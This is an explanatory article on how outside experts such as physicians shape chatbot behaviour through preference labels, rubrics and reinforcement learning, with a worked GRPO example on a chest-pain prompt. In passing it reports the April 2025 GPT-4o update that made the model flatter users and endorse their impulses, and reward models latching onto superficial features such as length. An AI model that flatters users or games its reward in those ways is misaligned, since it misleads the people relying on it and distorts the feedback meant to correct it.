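# Can outside experts change an AI model's behaviour through reinforcement learning?

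## What does it mean for outside experts to drive reinforcement learning?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that acquires most of its knowledge from a very large body of text. Its developer then adjusts the model's behaviour through further rounds of training, some of which involve outside experts, such as physicians, psychiatrists, teachers and lawyers who do not work for the company. The experts may write answers for the model to imitate, judge the answers it produces, or specify what a good answer must contain. Reinforcement learning is one way to use these judgements to change the model's behaviour. The model produces responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Because developers can use expert input and reinforcement learning separately, it takes some care to establish that the two together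 changed anything.

### How a model comes by its behaviour

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) in a text, adds one, and repeats. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers fit the model to trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), a model that had only been pretrained completed "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with the name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model with further training gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

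That further training is called post-training. Lambert, who has built several openly published models, thinks that pretraining limits how capable a model can become and that post-training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, though whether very large amounts of reinforcement learning teach something new is still an open question. If this is right, a physician who judges a model's answers is mostly selecting among replies the model could already have given, rather than teaching it new medicine.

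Post-training usually begins with imitation, called supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each successive word of those answers. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts instead, in a cycle that OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for software developers, summarises as "sample, grade, update". Nobody has to write a good answer in advance, as long as someone or something can tell better attempts from worse ones. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers this a large part of why the method works, because people find it far easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. A psychiatrist might recognise a dangerous reply in seconds but need half an hour to write a better one.

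*What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program, such as a test that runs a piece of code or checks the answer to a sum. No program can check whether a reply to a grieving parent was any good. For questions of that kind, the reward has to come directly or indirectly from human judgement, which developers capture in two main ways.

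One method uses preference labels. A rater, expert or not, compares two or more responses to the same prompt and records which is best. The label is relative, so the preferred response may still be poor. No group of people could label every response a model produces in training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response the raters would prefer, and uses its predictions as the reward.

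The other way uses a rubric, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines as a structured set of criteria for judging a response. A rubric for a question about chest pain might add points for advising emergency care and deduct points for a confident diagnosis. Another language model, the model grader, checks which criteria each response meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. The expert, or whoever writes the rubric, puts the expert's reasons into words, whereas a reward model trained on preference labels has to infer those reasons from many examples.

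Developers combine several kinds of training signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains its models to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the result. If an expert's judgement is used at all, it is therefore likely to be weighed against other signals.

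### Six routes from the expert to the model

The most indirect route is for experts to advise on policy. For example, a developer might ask a psychiatrist to comment on draft guidance about how a model should respond to someone who describes a delusion. The psychiatrist provides no training data, so the company's staff must turn the advice into examples or criteria, and they may not do so faithfully.

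Experts can also test a model for failures, which the industry calls red teaming. They try to provoke bad answers and hand over a record of what went wrong. This is not reinforcement learning either, although the prompts that exposed the failures can later become part of the training set.

When an expert writes ideal answers, the expert's own words enter the training data. The model then learns by imitation rather than by reinforcement learning, though for some purposes this may be the strongest influence an expert can have.

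When people speak of reinforcement learning from human feedback, they usually mean the kind in which people rank answers. Experts who rank answers contribute to reinforcement learning if the developer uses their labels to train a reward model, then uses that model's scores in further training. But the developer may use the labels only to measure a finished model, or may use them for direct preference optimisation. Lambert explains that this popular shortcut trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. In its basic form, the method falls outside the definition of reinforcement learning used here because it doesn't score new responses.

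Experts shape the reward more directly when they write the criteria that produce it. *Autorubric* (2026) includes a small demonstration on 402 prompts that test how well a model follows complicated instructions. Each prompt had about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts, and a model grader used them to produce a reward. On prompts held back from training, the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The average score on the training prompts rose for three passes through the data and then declined. A check with a different grader also suggested an improvement but was inconclusive, which leaves some doubt about how much of the gain reflects better responses rather than the choice of grader.

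Last, an outside organisation can run the training itself on a developer's model, with its own prompts and grader. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* describes such a service. OpenAI is now winding it down, but Microsoft (2026) still offers one.

Strictly speaking, outside experts drive reinforcement learning when their labels or criteria supply the reward, or when they run the training. In practice, a single project mixes several kinds of expert involvement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists four things that clinicians did for one update: they wrote ideal responses, analysed the model's responses, rated the safety of responses from different models, and gave general guidance. OpenAI says that it post-trained the model, but doesn't say whether the clinicians' ratings were used as a reward. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview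 *Universal Medical Intelligence*, Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, likewise described physicians as advisers, testers, and a source of evaluations and training data.

### Changing a model that people already use

A company that updates a deployed model has to keep everything else working for the people who rely on it, whereas a research team can discard a model after measuring it. Training a model on something new can damage its existing abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning seems to cause less of this than imitation does. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the amount of forgetting depends on how far the trained model's probabilities on the new task have moved from the original model's. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests one reason why imitation does more harm. Examples carry a style as well as a meaning, and fitting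 the style can disrupt earlier predictions even when every example is correct. The analysis covers a very simple model that chooses a single token, so it offers only an intuition about chatbots.

A deployed model is also harder to study, because its developer rarely changes one thing at a time. OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them into one update. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. To limit the damage quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, late on a Sunday. It began restoring the previous version of the model on the Monday. A developer can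 therefore change what users see overnight, without any training.

When OpenAI released the model update that the clinicians had worked on, it also changed the product. It expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. A user in distress might have received a better reply that month simply because the conversation had been moved to a different model.

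One advantage of deployment is that it produces dated versions of a model, which can be compared for evidence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates that update to October 3, 2025, and compares it with the August 15 version of GPT-5 and, for some purposes, with the older GPT-4o. The August version is the better baseline, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in far more than the clinicians' contribution. Even so, the August and October versions each combine multiple changes, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of that contribution.

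### From contractors to specialists

The people who first shaped a widely used language model in this way were not specialists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, whose training recipe became the standard for several years. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They used a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text. The contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate and ranked four to nine responses at a time. The researchers trained the reward model on these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 more prompts that needed no human labels.

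The training cost the model some skill on standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, so reinforcement learning can still cause some forgetting. The team recovered much of the loss by mixing in ordinary pretraining text. They acknowledged that the model had absorbed the views of the contractors and of the researchers who wrote their instructions, rather than human values at large. Those instructions generally told contractors to skip any item that required expertise they lacked, and such items are roughly where a general workforce reaches its limit.

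To get expertise it lacked for GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside specialists from August 2022. They came from fields including chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare, and they tested early versions of the model for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that their recommendations and data were used in the model's safety training. For example, an early version had explained how to make a dangerous chemical at home, so OpenAI collected more data to train the model to refuse such requests.

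The same training used an early form of rubric and model grader. A copy of GPT-4 used a human-written rubric to classify each response, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer, and the classification helped determine the reward. Most of the prompts came from real users' conversations, used with their consent, and testers had written some of the others. OpenAI describes the rubrics as its own work, so although the specialists found problems and supplied material, the company decided what would earn a reward.

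### Three claims to keep apart

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The two models differed in almost every respect, so the figure isn't evidence that outside experts or reinforcement learning caused the drop. The statement that outside experts changed a model through reinforcement learning contains three claims, and each can be true even if the next is false.

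The least demanding claim is that behaviour changed. A fair test compares the old and new versions on the same prompts under the same conditions, and the judges do not know which version is which. InstructGPT's behaviour had clearly changed, since contractors preferred the largest version to GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time.

To show that reinforcement learning changed a model's behaviour, a developer needs to compare the model with a version that went through every other training stage. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a version trained only by imitation, and InstructGPT's responses beat that version's in about 73% of comparisons. OpenAI's announcement about sensitive conversations doesn't include a comparison of this kind.

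The hardest claim to establish is that the experts' input caused the change in the model's behaviour, since ordinary raters, or a model grader using a rubric that no expert had seen, might have produced much the same reward. The InstructGPT team tested a related question by dividing its contractors into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors whose labels they were trained on, so one group could probably have replaced another with little effect. The claim about outside experts is that replacing them would matter. This can be tested directly by training the same model twice, once on the experts' labels or criteria and once on somebody else's, with everything else held fixed.

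## What can specialists contribute that ordinary raters cannot?

Replacing an ordinary rater's labels with a specialist's can change a model only if the two would judge its responses differently. Often they would agree, because anyone can see that a reply is rude or ignores the question, and there is little point in paying a cardiologist to label such replies. The reason to use specialists is that they can recognise bad responses that look good to a lay reader.

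### What a specialist notices

A patient on HealthTap, a website where physicians answer medical questions, asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema. A language model replied that the surgery might improve the condition but that this was "not guaranteed". The reply is cautious, polite and on topic, so a lay rater would have little reason to mark it down, but a clinician would reject it. Subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin, usually because a lung has collapsed, and doctors treat it by draining the air from the chest through a tube so that the lung can expand again. Lung reduction surgery is an elective operation for a different disease with a similar name. The physician who answered the patient began with "No". The model's caution arguably made its answer worse, because it treated a mix-up between two diseases as uncertainty about whether the surgery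 would work.

The exchange comes from Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They put 150 questions from the site to the model and asked four practising physicians whether each answer was accurate. The physicians' combined judgement was that 44% of the answers had low accuracy. Lay participants who did not know the source rated these answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as answers by doctors. Current models make fewer mistakes of this kind than the early model in the study, but a person who needs to ask a question still often lacks the knowledge to check the answer. Lay raters may also form a single general impression of an answer, while professionals judge several qualities separately. In *Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management*, doctors gave the same chatbots different marks for correctness,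 completeness and practicality, while the marks from patients' relatives did not differ significantly between these dimensions.

A factual error at least appears in the answer, but a rater can notice an omission only by already knowing what a full answer would contain. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, from ordering a urine test to starting an antibiotic. These ratings let the researchers count what each AI system left out as well as what it got wrong, and omissions made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors. In *IatroBench* (2026), where a language model does the scoring, all six models tested also did more harm by omission than by bad advice.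 If raters mostly mark down the errors they can see, they will miss most of the potential harm.

Other answers contain the right facts but give them the wrong weight, so a lay rater could check each fact and find nothing wrong. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, on 60 scenarios. Three physicians had used medical society guidelines to decide how urgent each scenario was. In an asthma scenario, the service identified early warning signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. According to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, it understated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies and told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers tested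 the service at a single point in early 2026, so the rate may have changed since.

Specialists also know the norms of their trade, which a correct answer can still break. For example, code may run well even if it has too few comments and doesn't follow established coding styles. In its guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference, a public set of preference labels, NVIDIA asks programmers to consider both comments and style.

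Guidelines of this kind are limited because much professional judgement is hard to write down. Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody can specify in advance what a model should do in every medical situation, and that "do no harm" does not settle most of them. A physician may still be quite sure which of two replies is better. Preference labels suit this kind of knowledge because the rater can choose without giving a reason.

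### How OpenAI organises its physicians

OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), they cover 60 countries, 49 languages and 26 specialties, and have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses.

OpenAI shares its plans and discusses strategy with some physicians as informal advisers. Others are more closely involved: they compare models' outputs, try to provoke failures, look for blind spots and test new products. Singhal likened this work to a data-labelling operation, but with much more conversation, since staff and physicians are in constant contact on Slack. Physicians tested ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's product for clinicians, in nine waves over six months before the company announced it in January 2026. The most closely involved physicians work directly with the research team, gathering the views of the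 hundreds of others and translating them into evaluations and training data.

The arrangement lets the larger group contribute judgements that its members could not fully explain, but the close advisers must then put the group's views into words, and something can be lost. Suppose a physician in a rural clinic dislikes an answer because it recommends a scan that no patient there could get. The objection will shape the model only if an adviser understands it and turns it into a criterion or an example. It is also unclear how much of the physicians' feedback is used in training. OpenAI says that the feedback is turned into rubrics and evaluation criteria that researchers use to measure responses, which is a narrower claim than Singhal's.

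### Experts and lay raters on the same responses

Measuring how much expertise changes the labels requires experts and ordinary raters to judge the same material. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had labelled every comparison. Jha's main analysis keeps the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time, and their labels differed 23.6% of the time when ties are counted.

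Both groups' labels nevertheless put the six models in the same order, so a developer who only wanted to know which model was best could have hired either group. Jha expects the choice of rater to matter more for training a reward model, which learns from each label separately, but did not train one. Some of the 9.2% gap may also be ordinary disagreement rather than an effect of expertise. Two experts looking at the same comparison gave different labels about half the time, and with only two experts per comparison, the study can't show how often another agreeing pair would have contradicted the first.

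The gap between specialists and ordinary raters has clearer consequences when a fault is pleasant to read. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit. They separated three things a reply can do: comfort the writer, offer another way of seeing the situation, and endorse the writer's account of what went wrong and who is to blame. Compared with its replies without a role instruction, the model endorsed more and offered fewer alternative views when told to answer as a close friend, and did the reverse when told to answer as a therapist.

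For a sample of these replies, the researchers recruited 94 lay adults and two raters from a university counselling programme. By majority vote, the lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked. They caught 86% of the comforting. They also found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, so a reward built from such ratings would do little to discourage a model from taking the user's side. Thirty instances are few, however, and the trained raters agreed much less about endorsement than about comfort, with a kappa of 0.40 against 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Endorsement is also not always a fault, since some people who complain of unfair treatment have been treated unfairly.

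The lay raters in this experiment used a simplified version of the experts' list of behaviours, but a gap remained between their ratings and the experts'. Two language models given the full list agreed more closely with the trained raters, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 for endorsement against the average of the two raters. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found something similar in 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Across 21 measures, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and a language model. Crowdworkers were less reliable than both the experts and the model.

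These results suggest that experts may be harder to replace in writing the criteria than in applying them. Language models don't seem to share the experts' taste by default. When Jha asked three models simply which response was better, all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Written criteria could plausibly explain the difference, but the tasks and models vary too much across these studies to prove it.

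The contrast is larger in creative writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) commissioned short passages in the style of well-known authors from language models and from writers trained in graduate programmes. Then 28 trained writers and 516 general readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, and their odds of choosing the AI passage for quality were about an eighth of their odds of choosing the human one. General readers preferred the AI passage, with odds of 1.82 to 1. The trained readers also agreed with one another far more about quality, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 among general readers.

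The trained readers' preferences are only partly explained. They liked a passage less the more confidently detection software classed it as machine-written, but the features the researchers measured, chiefly the density of clichés, accounted for just 16.4% of that link. The rest may reflect features nobody thought to measure, or judgement that experts can't easily explain. The trained readers had also written the human passages, so they may have favoured one another's work, though nobody judged their own.

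After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the preference reversed, and both experts and general readers preferred the AI passages, general readers by a wider margin. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that this kind of training shrank the gap between expert and lay judgements of quality from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. The value of expert raters therefore depends on whether the model has faults that trained readers notice and the public does not. Here the model lost those faults by imitating books, and no expert scored its responses for the training.

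Developers cannot run comparisons like these for every prompt, and some send specialist prompts to specialists. For the *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required a relevant degree for 4,918 science and mathematics samples, experience as a software engineer for 8,857 code samples, and fluency in the language for 8,063 multilingual samples. They set no such requirement for another 18,638 general samples. Three to five people labelled each sample and justified their choice in a sentence or two. One reason to use specialists is that, for some prompts, people outside the field cannot easily tell which response is better, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports in its account of building another preference dataset.

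Reward models trained on the HelpSteer3 data scored about 10 percentage points higher on two standard tests than earlier ones. The specialists' share of that gain is unknown, because the dataset was also more varied and four times the size of its predecessor, and no lay raters labelled the specialist samples for comparison. Raters agreed no more closely on the science subset (weighted kappa 0.894) than on the general one (0.896). Both figures are high partly because the team discarded outlying labels and samples with large disagreements.

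Credentials are a rough guide to what a person will notice. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, had three doctors assess the same 70 ChatGPT 3.5 answers to medication questions from staff at a German university hospital. The doctor with 23 years' experience found factual errors in 55.7% of the answers, the one with four years' experience in 32.9%, and the one in the first year of practice in 45.7%. With only one doctor at each level, the differences may be due to personal strictness, but a developer that hires by qualification alone will get that variation too.

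### When the model writes the better answer

In medicine, it has become less safe to assume that the expert knows something the model gets wrong. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test that scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. It also asked physicians to answer the questions themselves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians working alone scored lowest. Physicians who could edit answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved on them, but they could not improve on answers from the April 2025 models. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions, so the test measured them at an unfamiliar task.

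OpenAI's June 2026 comparison used physicians' ratings instead of that scoring system. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' on every quality it considered, including accuracy and completeness. OpenAI reports that the model missed warning signs, failed to ask for needed context and ignored local conditions of care less often than the physicians did. These are largely the omissions and misjudged risks that physicians were expected to catch.

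The announcement does not say whether the panel knew who had written each answer. If it did, it probably rated the model lower as a result, since Shekar and colleagues found that experts rated AI answers higher when they did not know the source. A more serious worry is that OpenAI had spent two years adjusting its models to the judgements of physicians in its network, so similar judges should rate the model's answers highly whether or not those answers serve patients as well.

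Physicians still have something to teach the model. The evidence that GPT-5.5 Instant writes better answers than physicians consists of physicians' ratings, so anyone who distrusts those ratings cannot rely on the result either. Judging is easier than writing, as Lambert observed, so a physician who could not have written the model's answer may still notice that it never asks about the patient's other medicines. A developer can also pool many judges, so that a kidney specialist checks what a family doctor wrote.

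Wu and colleagues provide some evidence that physicians still know things that a strong model leaves out. In a randomised study, 101 generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for the NOHARM cases with and without AI. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those without, but still scored below many AI systems working alone, often because they left out good recommendations that the AI had offered. GPT-5.4 also missed some appropriate steps that the physicians had included. The researchers calculated that plans combining both sets of recommendations would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the AI's. No physician produced such a plan in the study, so it remains unclear whether anyone can combine them this well in practice.

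It is uncertain how long specialists will be able to judge models' answers. Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that models already outperform physicians in some narrow respects, and described research into having AI help people with their critiques. Without such help, a physician is as poorly placed to spot a subtle error in an answer beyond their knowledge as the lay reader was with the reply about emphysema.

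Physicians would still have some questions to answer even if a model knew more medicine than they do. Whether to send a patient with ambiguous chest pain to hospital depends partly on how many needless visits are acceptable to avoid one missed heart attack, and a model's skill at writing does not settle that. It once made sense to train a model to imitate physicians' answers, but if its own answers are usually better, imitation could make them worse. Physicians can still improve the model by comparing two answers or by writing a criterion that neither answer meets.

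## How does an expert's judgement become a reward?

No physician can score every response that a model produces in training, so the developer has to encode the physician's judgement in a form that a computer can apply on its own. The two main encodings are preference labels and rubrics. A preference label records which response the physician preferred, but not why. A rubric records the physician's reasons as criteria worth points, but adding up the points can produce a verdict that the physician would reject.

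### From a choice to a reward model

Preference labels reach the model through a formula that two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. They assumed that every item in a comparison has a hidden strength, and that A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A is three times as strong as B, A should win three comparisons in four. A strength has to be positive, whereas a neural network can output any number, so developers write the strength as e (about 2.718) raised to the power of a reward, r. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the result:

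P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which converts the gap between two rewards into a probability. When the rewards are equal, each response should win half the time. A gap of 1 corresponds to about 73% of raters preferring A, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Adding 100 to every reward would leave the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the gap. Rewards are therefore relative, like the labels they are based on.

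The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of a response. To fit it, developers take a pair of responses that a rater has compared and adjust the model to raise the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. They do this by minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the reward model gives 0.5 to the response a psychiatrist preferred and 1.5 to the other. The gap is −1, so the formula gives the psychiatrist's choice a 27% chance, and the penalty is 1.31. If training moves the gap to +1, the penalty falls to 0.31. At +3 it is 0.05 and cannot fall much further, so the pairs that the reward model gets wrong change it most.

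InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Lambert explains that developers typically train a reward model on the data only once, because it starts to overfit when trained repeatedly on the same pairs.

Suppose an obstetrician compares two replies to someone with a headache. One recommends ibuprofen, which doctors advise against in late pregnancy. The other first asks whether the user is pregnant, and the obstetrician prefers it. That reply is also shorter and warmer, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. Given enough varied pairs, the reward model could learn to separate the question about pregnancy from the warm tone, because warm replies would sometimes lose. It may rely on whatever is easiest to detect if there are too few. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response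 length, formatting quirks and raters' biases among the superficial features that such models tend to overfit.

Developers usually discard the strength of the preference as well. Many raters use a five- or eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary choice before training. A physician who thinks that A could kill the patient then produces the same label as one who finds A slightly wordy. Meta tried to keep this information when it trained Llama 2 by requiring a larger gap between the two responses' rewards when the preference was strong. It dropped this method for Llama 3 because the improvement had diminished. Some datasets, such as HelpSteer3, also collect written explanations, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the choice.

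Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, raises the more basic objection that a single score assumes a person's preferences are stable and consistent. In practice, they drift during labelling and depend on how the rater sees the options. A physician might prefer A to B because it is safer, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. No three scores can reproduce those choices, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The reward model has to fit a compromise, which doesn't record the physician's three reasons, even though each is sensible.

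### From criteria to a score

With a rubric, the physician gives reasons at the start. OpenAI's HealthBench is the largest well-documented example in medicine. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians. It contains 5,000 conversations, some generated by models and others produced by people trying to make models fail. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the next reply in these conversations. The median is 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026).

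Each criterion in a rubric is a statement that is true or false of a response and is worth between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which a user is treating a haemophilia patient whose joint will not stop bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives a response 10 points if it tells the user in its first sentence or two to call for help, 7 if it mentions fluids, and 8 if it recommends a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 if the response never directs the user to emergency help.

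Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but OpenAI also used 34 shared criteria for behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed. At least one of these applies in 3,671 of the conversations. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a version of the test in a British government collection of evaluation code, reports that 39% of all the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy and only 8% the quality of communication. The emphasis on completeness should help catch omissions that lay raters tend to miss.

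Setting the points is the least systematic part. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test about pancreatic cancer with a similar scale, instructs its rubric writers to allocate points by clinical and informational importance, and gives them several AI-generated responses to test their wording on. Each writer must still decide whether a warning is worth 5 points or 8. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians gave no explicit rationale for ranking one criterion above another, so different items may follow different personal standards. It proposes generating criteria automatically from medical guidelines instead, which would make the weights easier to trace but limit them to questions that guidelines cover.

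A model grader then applies the criteria. In OpenAI's version, GPT-4.1 is given the conversation, the response and one criterion at a time, and marks each criterion as met or not met, with no half points. A program adds up the points for the criteria that the response met, including any negative ones, and divides the sum by the total of the rubric's positive points.

The haemophilia response that Ravichandran and colleagues scored earned 7 points for mentioning fluids, but it gave no specific dose and did not tell the user to call for help. It lost 10 points for the missing emergency advice, so its score was −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. Including that advice would have earned 10 points and avoided the 10-point penalty, raising the score by 20 points.

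Ravichandran and colleagues raise negative scores like this one to zero, whereas Inspect Evals keeps negative individual scores and limits only the average to the range from 0 to 1. If the score served as a reward, raising negative scores to zero would give a useless response and a dangerous one the same reward, so training could not favour the useless response over the dangerous one. Longer responses also have more chances to meet positive criteria. HealthBench Professional, a newer test with 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, adjusts scores for length, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports the adjusted scores.

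### From a test to a reward

OpenAI published HealthBench as a test. When it was released, Karan Singhal said it was meant to give AI researchers shared standards and healthcare organisations better evidence about what models can do. Its publication does not show that OpenAI has also used similar rubrics as rewards.

Other groups have used parts of HealthBench to train models. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a small model using rubrics to set its reward. Language models wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers, but one experiment used the physicians' own criteria for about 3,500 HealthBench conversations. The researchers held back 1,000 others for testing. *CLR-voyance* (2026) uses HealthBench's point scale and scoring formula in training a model to support decisions about hospital patients. Such training has raised scores on medical tests, but higher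 scores alone do not show how much the experts contributed.

Grading each criterion separately adds a great deal of work for the grader. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt, so a rubric of 11 criteria would require 176 decisions before the model could learn from that prompt. They also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This saves effort and avoids tuning the points by hand, but the grader then decides how much each criterion counts and can depart from the physician's weighting.

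### A worked example

Suppose a user writes that their father's chest feels tight and his left arm is numb, and asks what he should take. A physician writes four criteria for the response: it advises emergency care (+10), asks how long the symptoms have lasted (+5), states that the cause is uncertain (+3), and gives an unsupported drug dose (−6). A response can earn at most 18 points. The model writes four responses, and the grader checks each against the criteria.

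| Reply | Emergency care (+10) | Asks duration (+5) | States uncertainty (+3) | Unsupported dose (−6) | Points | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 9 | 0.50 | −0.47 |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | 13 | 0.72 | +0.36 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No | 5 | 0.28 | −1.30 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 18 | 1.00 | +1.40 |

A score alone does not tell the training algorithm what to do, because 13 points might be excellent for a difficult question and poor for an easy one. Some older algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well the model should be expected to do. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without one. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 for mathematical problems, and it has since become common in training with rubrics. It samples several responses to the same prompt and judges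 each against the others. As *Part I* (2025) sets out, the result for each response is its advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The four replies average 11.25 points, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 4.82. Reply 1 earned 2.25 points less than the average, so its advantage is −2.25 divided by 4.82, or −0.47. Scores out of 1 give the same result, because the difference and the standard deviation are both 18 times smaller. The standard deviation here comes from dividing by four. Some software divides by three, which would make every advantage about 13% smaller, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect how informative the estimate is.

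Training then adjusts the model so that replies with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The probability of reply 4, which did everything the physician wanted, increases the most. Reply 2 becomes slightly more likely, although it never asked about duration. Reply 1 becomes somewhat less likely because of the dose, and reply 3, which asked a sensible question but did not send someone with a possible heart attack to hospital, becomes much less likely. Each change is small. GRPO limits how much a single update can alter the probability of any word, and usually adds a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model.

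The physician's criteria distinguish between the parts of a reply, but the version of reinforcement learning used in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani et al., 2026) gives every word of a reply the same advantage. The sentence in reply 1 that recommends an ambulance therefore becomes less likely, along with the unsupported dose. Similar sentences in replies 2 and 4 become more likely, so over many prompts the model should recommend an ambulance more often and give unsupported doses less often. The physician had written down which part was at fault, but the model learns this only through repetition.

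The number of points can decide the direction of training as well as its strength. If the physician had deducted 1 point for the unsupported dose rather than 6, reply 1 would have earned 14 points, the group would have averaged 12.5, and the reply's advantage would have been +0.32. Training would then have made reply 1 more likely, despite the unsupported dose. The complaint about unexplained weights is therefore stronger for training than for testing, because a weight that seems minor when a rubric is used to compare whole models can reverse what a model learns from a particular prompt.

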